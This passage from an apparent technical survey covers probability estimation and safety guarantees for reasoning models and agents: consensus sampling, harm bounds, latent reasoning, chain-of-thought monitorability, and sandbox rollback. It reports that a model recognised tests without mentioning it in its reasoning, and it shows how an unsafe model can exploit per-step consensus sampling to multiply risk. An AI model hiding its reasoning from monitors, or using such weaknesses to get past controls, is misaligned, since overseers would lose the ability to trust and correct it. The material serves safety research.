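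Separate traces help here too. The software draws one trace from each model, z from p and z′ from the trusted model, and compares only the conditional probabilities of the answer. If it returns y only when p(y|x, z) is at most 2^κ times safe(y|x, z′), then a single draw returns y with probability at most 2^κ × safe(y|x), because averaging safe(y|x, z′) over z′ again gives the trusted model's true marginal.

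The KL divergence between transcripts is easier to measure but gives a weaker guarantee, because it is only an average. A tester with likelihood access to both models can estimate it from samples. By the chain rule, it too is never below the KL divergence between answers. But suppose a model raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then less than 0.01 bits, and a sample of 100 transcripts will include no harmful ones 90% of the time. Vyas and colleagues therefore also require that the logarithm of the probability ratio is rarely far from its average, and they add the probability of a large deviation to their bound.

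### Rejecting answers that are likely to cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule based on how likely harm would be if the system gave a particular answer or took a particular action. The rule doesn't need the probability of the answer itself. A hidden trace in the model that proposes the answer makes no difference, because the rule is applied to each proposal after the model has made it.

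The rule uses a set of theories about the world. Each theory has a posterior probability, which is how plausible the theory is given the data so far, and each predicts a probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories for a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

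The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0466. A system with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action, but if C is true, the real probability is 0.4. The cautious rule instead uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is C, so the system rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations from a fixed source, the cautious rule's value is never below the true probability of harm, if the true theory is in the set and has a positive prior probability (its plausibility before any data).

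Data that an agent collects while acting isn't independent in this way. For such data, the rule ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept. With α = 0.2, the rule keeps A and B, and the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.1, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 0.4. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If that prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005, so the rule has to keep some very implausible theories.

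Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a game with ten possible actions and at most 25 steps, in which a reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. There were 1,024 candidate theories, few enough to compute every posterior probability exactly. The rule rarely rejected an action when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent, and it rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so both explosions and rewards were low. Even a rule that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

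Hidden reasoning can still matter if a reasoning model predicts the harm. Suppose a theory's probability of harm is the chance that the model answers "yes" when asked whether an action is harmful. That chance is an answer marginal, but it has only two possible answers, so sampling gives a usable upper bound. For example, 300 runs without a "yes" put the probability below 1% with 95% confidence. The model's "yes" rate may still differ from the real chance of harm.

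The posterior over theories is harder to compute. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest some of the methods that researchers use to sample reasoning traces, including those of Phan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. These methods have the same weakness here, since a sampler that misses a plausible theory that predicts harm makes the bound too low. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of harm, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

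### Requirements and costs

In the table, the safe direction of error is the one that makes the software more cautious.

| Method | Query needed | Safe direction of error | Main cost for a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling with answer marginals | Exact p(y\|x) from every model | Smallest probabilities too low, average too high | The exact values are generally unavailable |
| Consensus sampling on transcripts | p(z, y\|x) from every model | No estimate needed | Abstains often if the models reason differently |
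| Consensus sampling with confidence bounds | Many fresh runs of every model | Lower bounds too low, upper bounds too high | Thousands of runs, and abstention on rare wordings |
| Agreement between two samples | Sampling access | No estimate needed | Practical only for short answers |
| Consensus sampling with one trace per model | p(y\|x, z) after each model's own trace | No estimate needed | One trace per model in each round, and abstention if the traces lead to different answers |
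| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Exact p(y\|x) from every model | As for consensus sampling, but only before the fallback | The fallback has no useful limit on risk when overlap is low |
| Max-divergence limit on transcripts | p(z, y\|x) from the model and the trusted model | Divergence too high | Rejects harmless differences in reasoning, or allows a very loose limit |
| Bayesian harm rule | Posterior over theories, and the probability of harm under each | Probability of harm too high | The posterior is hard to compute, and caution blocks harmless actions |

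## Does a deterministic reasoning trace restore exact answer probabilities?

A deterministic trace does restore the exact probability of any particular answer, provided that nothing before the answer is random. If the trace is a fixed function of the prompt, z = g(x), that trace has probability 1 and every other trace has probability 0. The sum over traces then has one term:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, g(x)).

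With a deterministic reasoning trace, the model can still sample its answer at random. To get the probability of a chosen answer, the software computes the trace once and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens given that trace, as it would for a model that answers directly. Consensus sampling could use these probabilities without modification.

Latent reasoning, in which the model reasons in vectors that people can't read directly, is the best-known way to get a deterministic trace, but a written trace can also be deterministic.

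### Reasoning in vectors

At each step of an ordinary model's trace, the last layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Softmax turns the hidden state into probabilities, and the software draws a token from them. That draw is the only intended source of randomness, and latent reasoning omits it.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version called Coconut. After the question, the software inserts a marker that opens the latent mode. The network then takes its last hidden state as the next input, in place of a token's vector, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. A second marker returns it to ordinary text, and it writes the answer. The prompt fully determines everything between the markers, so the chain rule gives p(y|x) exactly. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*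 (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also describes Coconut's thoughts as deterministic.

Newer methods differ in the vectors they use and in how they train the model. Soft Thinking feeds back a mixture of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). CODI trains a model to reason in vectors by imitating its own written reasoning, and SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into a written step. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared CODI and SIM-CoT with written reasoning on a small Llama model. The table shows their results beside those of Hao and colleagues.

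| Model and test | Direct answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 34.1% (Coconut) | 42.9% |
| GPT-2, logic puzzles (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 97.0% (Coconut) | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 25.5% | 55.5% (CODI), 56.1% (SIM-CoT) | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense questions (ECQA) | 68.3% | 66.4% (CODI), 64.4% (SIM-CoT) | 62.9% |

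Latent reasoning is much better than none on maths, but worse than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut by starting with written steps and gradually replacing them with vectors. Its large gain on logic puzzles is weak evidence that the vectors help, because a model that went through the same stages without vectors still scored 95.5%. The clearer advantage is speed, since Coconut needed about 8 tokens and vectors per maths problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning.

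A continuous thought can hold several options at once. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch to text after one continuous thought in one puzzle, the model spread its probability over four possible next steps, with 0.33 on the most likely. After two continuous thoughts, it put 0.87 on a single step. This process resembles a search through several traces in parallel, but it doesn't compute the answer marginal of a model that writes its reasoning. Reasoning in continuous thoughts defines a new model with its own answer probabilities, which are easy to compute.

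### Where randomness can return

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, pass the hidden state through some of their layers several times before producing a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its middle two layers three times, so the data pass through eight layers in total. The loops add computation but no randomness, so the answer probabilities are exact if the model then answers directly. If it also samples a written trace, the loops do not shorten the sum over possible traces.

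Looping can work well in small models. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, Ouro averaged 66.9% on five programming tests, higher than three of the four ordinary coding models they listed.

Some recurrent models start from a random state, so the answer marginal is an average over all starting states. *C-voting* (2026) describes such models and a way to choose the best of several runs from different starting states. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports "path independence" in a recurrent-depth model, which means that different starting states tend to lead to the same result. The average should then be close to the value from any one starting state, but the difference may still matter for an answer with a probability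 of one in a million. The software can avoid the problem by fixing the starting state.

A random stopping time does less damage. Hao and colleagues tried both a fixed number of vectors and a classifier that decides after each vector whether to stop, and found that they worked about equally well. A classifier with a fixed threshold keeps the process deterministic. Even if the software used the classifier's output as a probability and drew the decision at random, the sum would be short, because every run follows the same vectors until it stops:

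p(y|x) = Σ_k p(stop after k vectors) × p(y|x, first k vectors).

With a limit of 100 vectors, this has 100 terms.

Sampled text between the vectors is a bigger problem. Computing the exact answer probability again requires summing over all possible traces, and each version of the text can lead to different later vectors.

### GPT-6 Astra

No leading commercial model is publicly known to reason entirely in vectors. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Fortune (2026), only part of the architecture uses the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, but replied that the depth of its computation is "within a factor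 of two of GPT-4". This suggests that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. In that case, the marginal probability of each answer is still a sum over written traces.

Astra's reasoning has nevertheless become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's report of a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. The cause is uncertain. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes the public evidence as consistent with a large contribution from greater depth. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers who studied models from GPT-5 to Astra pointed to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as growing ability. If looping did contribute, it made Astra's reasoning somewhat less readable without making its answer probabilities easier to compute.

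### How much of the reasoning can an auditor read?

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, measures how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. Its measure is the longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through readable text. For one pass through a standard transformer, this is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂(hidden size) + log₂(context length) + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. If it reasons in text, the figure is the same for a trace of any length, because each token is a readable checkpoint. If it reasons in 1,000 successive vectors, the depth is about 5.2 million. Redwood found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000.

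An auditor can try to decode the vectors. The usual tool is the logit lens. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector to show which tokens the vector makes most likely (*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, 2026). Hao and colleagues used a similar method and found that Coconut's first vector in a maths problem often corresponded to an intermediate result. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) tracked the vectors of a latent reasoning model through simple calculations. When the model was right, the correct digit appeared among the five most likely tokens about midway and then rose to the top, whereas the candidates kept shifting when it was wrong. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct written steps from the vectors "with high fidelity".

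These results are encouraging, but with calculations and training problems that have written solutions, the researcher knows what to look for. An auditor often doesn't know what a harmful line of reasoning would contain.

Ferreira and colleagues tested a more realistic task, giving each model questions with and without a hint that stated the correct answer. A monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. Monitors were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On maths, a monitor that read the logit-lens output did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the decoder in SIM-CoT produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector.

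In most cases the best monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations as it wrote the answer. The probe still performed well on a new set of maths problems, scoring 0.87 for CODI, 0.85 for SIM-CoT and 0.91 for written reasoning. On new commonsense questions it scored 0.74, 0.53 and 0.76, so for SIM-CoT it was barely better than guessing. The study covers one model with a billion parameters and one behaviour, which the researchers had strengthened by further training. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour, so it can't easily detect unexpected behaviour.

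Anthropic has a more general tool, in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, it found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning.

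Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that models such as GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes without writing any reasoning. But models still have to write out longer reasoning, which gives a monitor a chance to catch it.

The companies say they value being able to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and warns that changes in training could undermine it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar view. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly urged developers to study how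 to preserve readable reasoning. After the reports about Astra, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" (TNW, 2026). But OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease it had measured. It also says it monitors all of Astra's external use with tools for misaligned behaviour. Redwood proposes that companies disclose how much hidden computation their architectures allow, which they can work out before training begins.

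### Keeping the trace readable

Exact probabilities require a deterministic trace, but that trace can still be readable. The software can generate it by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and then sample the answer from the model. The sum over traces again has one term, and an auditor can read that trace.

In the comparisons above, both groups of researchers used greedy decoding, so the written reasoning was as deterministic as the vectors. On GSM8K, written reasoning was more accurate than the vectors by about six percentage points on the Llama model and nine on GPT-2. For a developer who wanted exact answer probabilities on maths from these small models, speed was the only reason to give up readable reasoning.

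Greedy decoding can get stuck repeating a passage on long traces, because no random draw breaks the pattern. It also rules out voting over several different traces, which did much better than greedy decoding in the GSM8K results of Phan and colleagues. Much of that gap may come from the vote, so those results don't show how one greedy trace compares with one sampled trace.

A fixed random seed avoids the possible loss in quality. Software draws tokens using pseudo-random numbers, which it computes from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and prompt, it produces the same numbers and the same trace, so the answer probability is exact for that seed. Across all seeds, the traces follow the model's ordinary distribution, so their average quality is the same as with ordinary sampling.

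### Rounding errors

In practice, even greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, often isn't deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) used it to run the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. The runs produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

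The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token may then change.

The trace depends on how busy the server is. A server groups requests from many users, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same effect gave Price and colleagues slightly different probabilities for the same text. Thinking Machines shows that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main reason, because the network's calculations give identical results when the server repeats exactly the same batch of requests.

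The answer marginal then becomes a sum again, with one term for each version of the trace, weighted by how often the server's load produces that version. There may be only a few versions, but nobody knows their weights. Longer traces are more likely to change. If rounding changes one token in 10,000 on average, a trace of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of changing somewhere. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, since a small shift in the probabilities can put the same random number in a different token's range.

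Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the size of the group. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The company had not put much effort into optimising the code. A change of hardware or software version could still alter the trace.

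An operator can avoid the slowdown for repeated prompts by storing the trace and reusing it. Rounding then slightly changes the answer's token probabilities but doesn't affect the trace.

Rounding errors probably affect latent reasoning less than reasoning in tokens. Latent reasoning doesn't choose between tokens, so a small error changes the next vector slightly instead of replacing a whole word. The answer probability should then also change only slightly, unless later steps amplify the error.

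### Random vectors

Deterministic vectors give the model only one line of reasoning per prompt, so drawing more samples can't explore other approaches. Some newer methods therefore make the vectors random. The answer marginal is then an integral over all possible vectors u = (u₁, …, u_K):

p(y|x) = ∫ p(u|x) × p(y|x, u) du.

Here p(u|x) is a probability density, since any exact vector has probability zero. One such method, LaDiR, produces its vectors by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it over many steps. LaDiR has no simple left-to-right formula for the density.

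The method of Tu and colleagues, called NF-CoT, does. At each step the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next vector, and the software draws the number from that normal distribution. The density of a whole latent trace is the product

p(u|x) = p(u₁|x) × p(u₂|x, u₁) × … × p(u_K|x, u₁, …, u_{K−1}),

where each factor has an exact value. Multiplying it by p(y|x, u) gives the exact joint density of a latent trace and an answer. This is the same position as with a written trace, where p(z, y|x) is available and the answer marginal isn't.

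NF-CoT used 64 vectors and averaged 68.8% on the five programming tests, compared with 61.6% for LaDiR and 55.8% for the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. On one of the tests, HumanEval+, NF-CoT's success rate rose from 78.3% with one attempt to 97.5% with 128 attempts. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that different random vectors lead to different solutions. If so, the probability of a solution after one latent trace can differ greatly from its marginal probability.

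A tester with white-box access could estimate the integral by importance sampling. The weight has 64 factors instead of thousands, but each factor covers a whole vector, so having fewer steps doesn't guarantee usable weights. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 1% of its standard deviation. The total divergence is 64,000 × 0.01²/2 = 3.2 nats, which requires about 25 samples by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. If the shifts are 5%, the divergence is 80 nats, which requires more than 10³⁴ samples.

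### What the exact value describes

An exact answer probability computed from a fixed trace applies only to a system that uses that trace. If a company audits its model with greedy traces but gives users sampled ones, it has measured only one term of the sum over traces. In the toy case from the first section, the fixed trace would most likely be an early refusal, so the company would measure a probability of 0.001 for the harmful answer, while users would get that answer with probability 0.0174.

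Giving users the fixed trace makes the number accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make the model safer. Suppose 1,000 prompts all behave like the toy case, and the software derives a different seed from each prompt. About 600 prompts will then have a harmful-answer probability of 0.001, 390 will have 0.02, and 10 will have 0.9. The average is still 0.0174, which was every prompt's probability before the trace was fixed. Most prompts are now safer, but an attacker who finds one of the ten can use it repeatedly and get the harmful answer nine times out of ten.

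A tester can find those ten prompts by computing one trace for each of the 1,000, which would be impossible if every run drew a new trace. The developer can then block those prompts or retrain the model. But rewording a prompt changes the seed and therefore the trace, so the results don't apply to untested prompts.

The exact probability is least informative when the trace settles the answer. Suppose a model reaches diagnosis A in 60% of its sampled traces and B in the rest, and each trace makes its conclusion nearly certain. If the trace is fixed to one that leads to A, the exact probability of A might be 0.999. The tester could have learned almost as much from a single run, and the 0.999 doesn't reflect the 60–40 split, which showed how unsure the model was. A doctor who took 0.999 as the model's confidence in A would greatly overestimate it.

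A deterministic trace helps more with estimating the probability of rare harmful answers. That probability is still a sum over many wordings, but they all follow the same trace, so the importance weights cover only the answer's tokens and don't build up over a long trace. Methods that work for models without a trace, such as the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues, could then work for reasoning models too. They would still need white-box access, and the developer would have to serve users the same deterministic traces.

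## What is the probability of an agent's trajectory when tools and the world take part?

An agent's trajectory has a probability only if the responses of the tools, websites and people it deals with also have probabilities, which testers rarely know. A tester with likelihood access can still compute the model's contribution to the trajectory's probability exactly. This is enough to calculate how much more likely one model is than another to produce the same trajectory, because the unknown response probabilities cancel in the ratio.

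An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. At each step, the model writes reasoning and then an action, such as a search query or a command that deletes a file. The software carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input for the next step.

### The model's factors and the environment's

Write c_t for the prompt and everything that has happened before step t, z_t for the reasoning at that step, a_t for the action and o_t for the observation. A trajectory τ with T steps then has the probability

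P(τ|x) = Π_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t, a_t|c_t) × e(o_t|c_t, a_t).

The factors p come from the model. The factors e come from the environment, which is everything outside the model that responds to its actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. This example leaves out the agent's reasoning for now. The agent asks for a list of folders with probability 0.9. With probability 0.02, the list comes back without the label that marks one folder as a backup. The agent then deletes that folder with probability 0.3. This trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0054. A tester can get the 0.9 and the 0.3 from the model's token probabilities, but the model's weights don't determine the 0.02.

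The probability of harm is the total probability of the trajectories in a set U of harmful trajectories. The sum now covers what the environment might return as well as what the model might write.

If the log contains only actions and observations, its probability is also a sum over the possible hidden reasoning traces. This sum factors into a separate sum for each action if the software deletes the reasoning after each step. If earlier reasoning stays in the model's context for later steps, the probability is a single sum over every combination of traces.

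*ProbGuard* (2025) treats the agent and its environment as one random system. Its probabilities describe the two together, so probabilities measured with one set of tools may not apply with another.

### Unknown and undefined probabilities

In many cases the response probabilities exist but nobody knows them. Over a given week, a search engine returns each result with some frequency, and a tester can sample the results by running searches. A company could also record how an airline's customers respond to an agent.

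Simulated users are cheaper, but they can give very different results. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared them with people on τ²-Bench, a test for customer-service agents. Agents succeeded in 61% of conversations with people, but in only 7% to 40% of those with simulators based on a small Llama model. Mistakes by the simulators caused some of this gap. After the researchers removed failures caused by the user or the environment, the success rate was 75% with people and 70% with the best simulator.

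An agent's probability of success can depend as much on the simulated user as on the model. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured the probability that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task. For GPT-5.4-nano on a set of booking tasks, this probability fell from 0.532 with an ordinary simulated user to 0.168 with an uncooperative one with the same goals.

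In other cases there is no probability to estimate until someone specifies one. Suppose an agent posts a false report about a bank and customers rush to withdraw their money. Nobody can rerun that day to count how often the panic happens. Other agents and attackers raise a similar problem because they may change their behaviour once they learn how this agent works, and past frequencies would then no longer apply.

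A tester can choose a set of plausible environments and report the worst result. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) does this for users whose behaviour is uncertain, defining a plan's safety as its probability of staying safe under the least favourable model in the set. If three models of the user give probabilities of harm of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the tester reports 0.2, which may not hold for users unlike all three.

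### What cancels in a ratio

Suppose an older version of the model would list the folders with probability 0.8 and delete the backup with probability 0.1. The same trajectory has probability 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0016 under that version. The new model's probability is 0.0054/0.0016 ≈ 3.4 times as high. The tester could have found this ratio without knowing the 0.02, because it cancels and leaves (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.1).

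In general, if the environment responds to both models in the same way after the same history,

P(τ|x)/Q(τ|x) = Π_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t, a_t|c_t)/q(z_t, a_t|c_t),

where Q is the trajectory's probability under the second model, q.

Reinforcement learning relies on a closely related fact. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's weights θ to make trajectories with a high reward r(τ) more likely. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of model terms and environment terms, and only the model terms depend on θ. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

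E[r(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(z_t, a_t|c_t)].

Developers can train an agent to use the web without any model of how websites respond.

Off-policy evaluation uses the ratio itself. A company takes trajectories that its old model produced, weights each harmful one by P/Q and each harmless one by zero, and averages the weights of all the trajectories. The average estimates how often the new model would cause harm, and the new model doesn't have to generate any trajectories.

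Angell and colleagues sketch a version for conversations, which they have not tested. The tester draws a first message from real data, samples each reply y_t from a steered proposal and gets each following message from a user simulator. The estimate is the average of

[Π_t p(y_t|c_t)/q(y_t|c_t)] × h(conversation),

where h is 1 if the judge finds the conversation harmful and 0 otherwise.

The user's probabilities drop out of the weight, but they still affect which conversations the tester sees. In the disk example, suppose a simulated tool leaves out the backup label 10% of the time instead of 2%. Every weight would still be exact, but the estimated probability of this kind of deletion would be five times too high.

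### Weights over many steps

Yang and colleagues give a formula in which n weighted trajectories are worth, on average, about n × e^(−D₂) ordinary ones. D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order two between the target and the proposal, which equals the logarithm of the average squared weight. When the steps are independent, their divergences add, so the useful share of the sample shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

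Suppose two actions are equally likely at each step under the target, but have probabilities of 60% and 40% under the proposal. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4 ≈ 1.042 per step. As a result, 10,000 trajectories sampled from the proposal have an effective sample size of about 1,300 after 50 steps and about three after 200.

Reasoning makes this much worse because its tokens also contribute to the weight. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 50 steps, the weight covers 100,000 tokens. Under Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a proposal for a one-in-a-million harm would then beat plain sampling only if its average divergence were below about 0.00014 nats per token. The limit for a single transcript of 10,000 tokens is ten times higher.

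The tester can shorten the product. If the agent deletes the backup at step 5, the weight needs to cover only the first five steps, because the later factors average to one. The tester can also limit steering to steps where the model is about to do something risky, such as running a command that changes files. These steps may be easier to recognise than the turning points within a reasoning trace.

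Long interactions can be hard to measure even without weights. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) models conversations in which each message depends on the one before. Feedback strength is the user's sensitivity to the model's replies multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the user's messages. If this product is below 1, a comparison of two models becomes more precise as conversations get longer. At 1, the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and above 1 it grows exponentially. These results come from a simple linear model, so they may describe real conversations only roughly.

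### When the environment's terms do not cancel

Some models call tools inside their hidden reasoning. A company that keeps the full record can still compute the ratio for a trajectory, but an outsider who sees only the final answer can't. Even the company can't cancel the environment's terms in a ratio of answer marginals, because each marginal is a sum over tool results. Suppose a hidden web search returns either page A or page B. One model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 after page A and 0.1 after page B, and another does so with probability 0.5 and 0.3. If the search engine returns page A 10% of the time, the marginals are 0.18 and 0.32, so the second model is riskier, but if it returns page A 90% of the time, they are 0.82 and 0.48, so the first is riskier.

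Cancellation can also fail when another model rewrites the context, for example by summarising earlier steps to save space. If both agents use the same summariser and the log includes the summary, the summariser is part of the environment and its terms cancel. If the log leaves the summary out, the tester doesn't know what the agent read. If each agent summarises its own history, the tester has to count the summary's tokens as part of the agent's output.

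*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes an agent's behaviour as depending on both the model and the software that formats its input and interprets its output. Different texts may trigger the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that trigger it. Logging the exact text avoids this sum, because the probability can be computed for that text alone.

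Finally, the environment may respond differently to the two agents. A website might answer one agent's requests with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.8, perhaps because it blocks visitors that click too fast. Each successful visit multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. After 50 successful visits, a tester who ignores this difference gets the ratio wrong by a factor of about 360.

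A user who only reacts to what the model writes does not cause this problem, because the same history leads to the same probabilities for the user's response. But the two models will face different tasks. Li gives an example where a new model writes better emails than the old one, so its users move on to harder requests. On the second request, the new model succeeds 72.2% of the time and the old one 83.3%, although the new model is at least as good on both easy and hard requests. The cancellation also fails if users bring such habits from earlier conversations that are missing from the log.

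### Consensus sampling on whole trajectories

Consensus sampling needs only ratios, so it can work on trajectories. Each of the k models can produce a candidate trajectory, and all of them then score it. Every score contains the same environment factors, which cancel in the acceptance ratio:

acceptance probability = [average of the s smallest Π_t p_i(z_t, a_t|c_t)] / [average of all k of these products].

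The risk theorem still applies, with U as the set of harmful trajectories and each model's risk measured in the same environment. Kalai and colleagues name agentic interactions as an open question for their method. As this calculation shows, these interactions are difficult because the algorithm may reject a trajectory after the agent has already acted.

The method with one trace per model also extends to trajectories, and it compares only the actions because comparing the reasoning too would cause frequent abstention. At each step, every model writes its own reasoning after the shared history of actions and observations. The software carries out an action from the model it picked for that round and scores the sequence of actions under each model's own reasoning. As before, averaging over the reasoning gives each model's true probability for the actions and observations, so the limit on risk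 is unchanged.

### Undoing actions

To reject a trajectory, the software has to return the environment to its starting state. It can do this in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer system, but not after sending an email or a payment. Even a web search can reveal a secret to the site that receives the query, and deleting the sandbox won't undo that.

Researchers who train agents already save and restore sandboxes. *Belayer* (2026) saves the files, the running programs and the model's context together while the model is writing its next response. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the disk after every step and bans background programs, so everything that lasts between steps is on the disk. For the coding agents in *RippleCP* (2026), saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring 9.7 seconds, though this method did not capture running programs.

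Restoring only part of a system can leave it inconsistent. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a database from a Python program. Restoring only the database leaves Python with outdated information about it, while restoring only Python leaves the agent's trial changes in the database. External services are harder to restore. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) captures even a browser's memory, but the paper warns that a restored system may behave differently if it depends on such services.

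An accepted trajectory also has to take effect outside the sandbox. Once the algorithm accepts it, the software can copy over the changed files and send any emails it was holding. If the agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue, the software has to simulate the reply or accept the first part of the trajectory separately.

### Accepting one action at a time

The software could instead run consensus sampling on each proposed action before carrying it out. A rejected action would then exist only as text, so there would be nothing to undo. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) already has a second model pick one of several proposed actions at each step. With four proposals, the agents needed about 40% fewer steps, and with eight, about 50% fewer. But the second model picks the action it judges best, so this method has no guarantee like that of consensus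 sampling.

With consensus sampling at each step, the guarantee becomes far weaker. Take two models, one of them safe. At each step, the algorithm returns an action with at most R times the safe model's probability. Over T steps, these factors multiply, so a harmful trajectory can be up to

Rᵀ

times as likely as under the safe model. For R = 2 and 50 steps, this is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

An unsafe model can exploit much of this. Suppose harm requires 50 particular choices in a row, and the safe model makes each one half the time. On its own, the safe model causes the harm with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the unsafe model always makes the harmful choice, consensus sampling with two rounds makes that choice with probability 0.75 at each step and otherwise abstains. All 50 harmful choices then occur with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is over 600 million times the safe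 model's risk.

Using one round at each step removes the multiplication, but the agent rarely finishes. In the table, two models choose between two harmless actions at each of 50 steps. One model chooses each action half the time, and the other chooses them 60% and 40% of the time.

| Procedure | Chance of finishing all 50 steps | Limit on risk, compared with the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, 2 rounds | 72% | 2 times |
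| Five segments of ten actions, 2 rounds each | 71% | 32 times |
| One action at a time, 2 rounds each | 61% | 10¹⁵ times |
| One action at a time, 1 round each | 0.5% | Equal to the safe model's risk |

The limits hold for any unsafe model. In this example the models overlap by 0.9 at every step, so accepting one action at a time with two rounds multiplies the risk by only 1.1 per step, or about 117 in total. But an unsafe model can reduce the overlap at any step.

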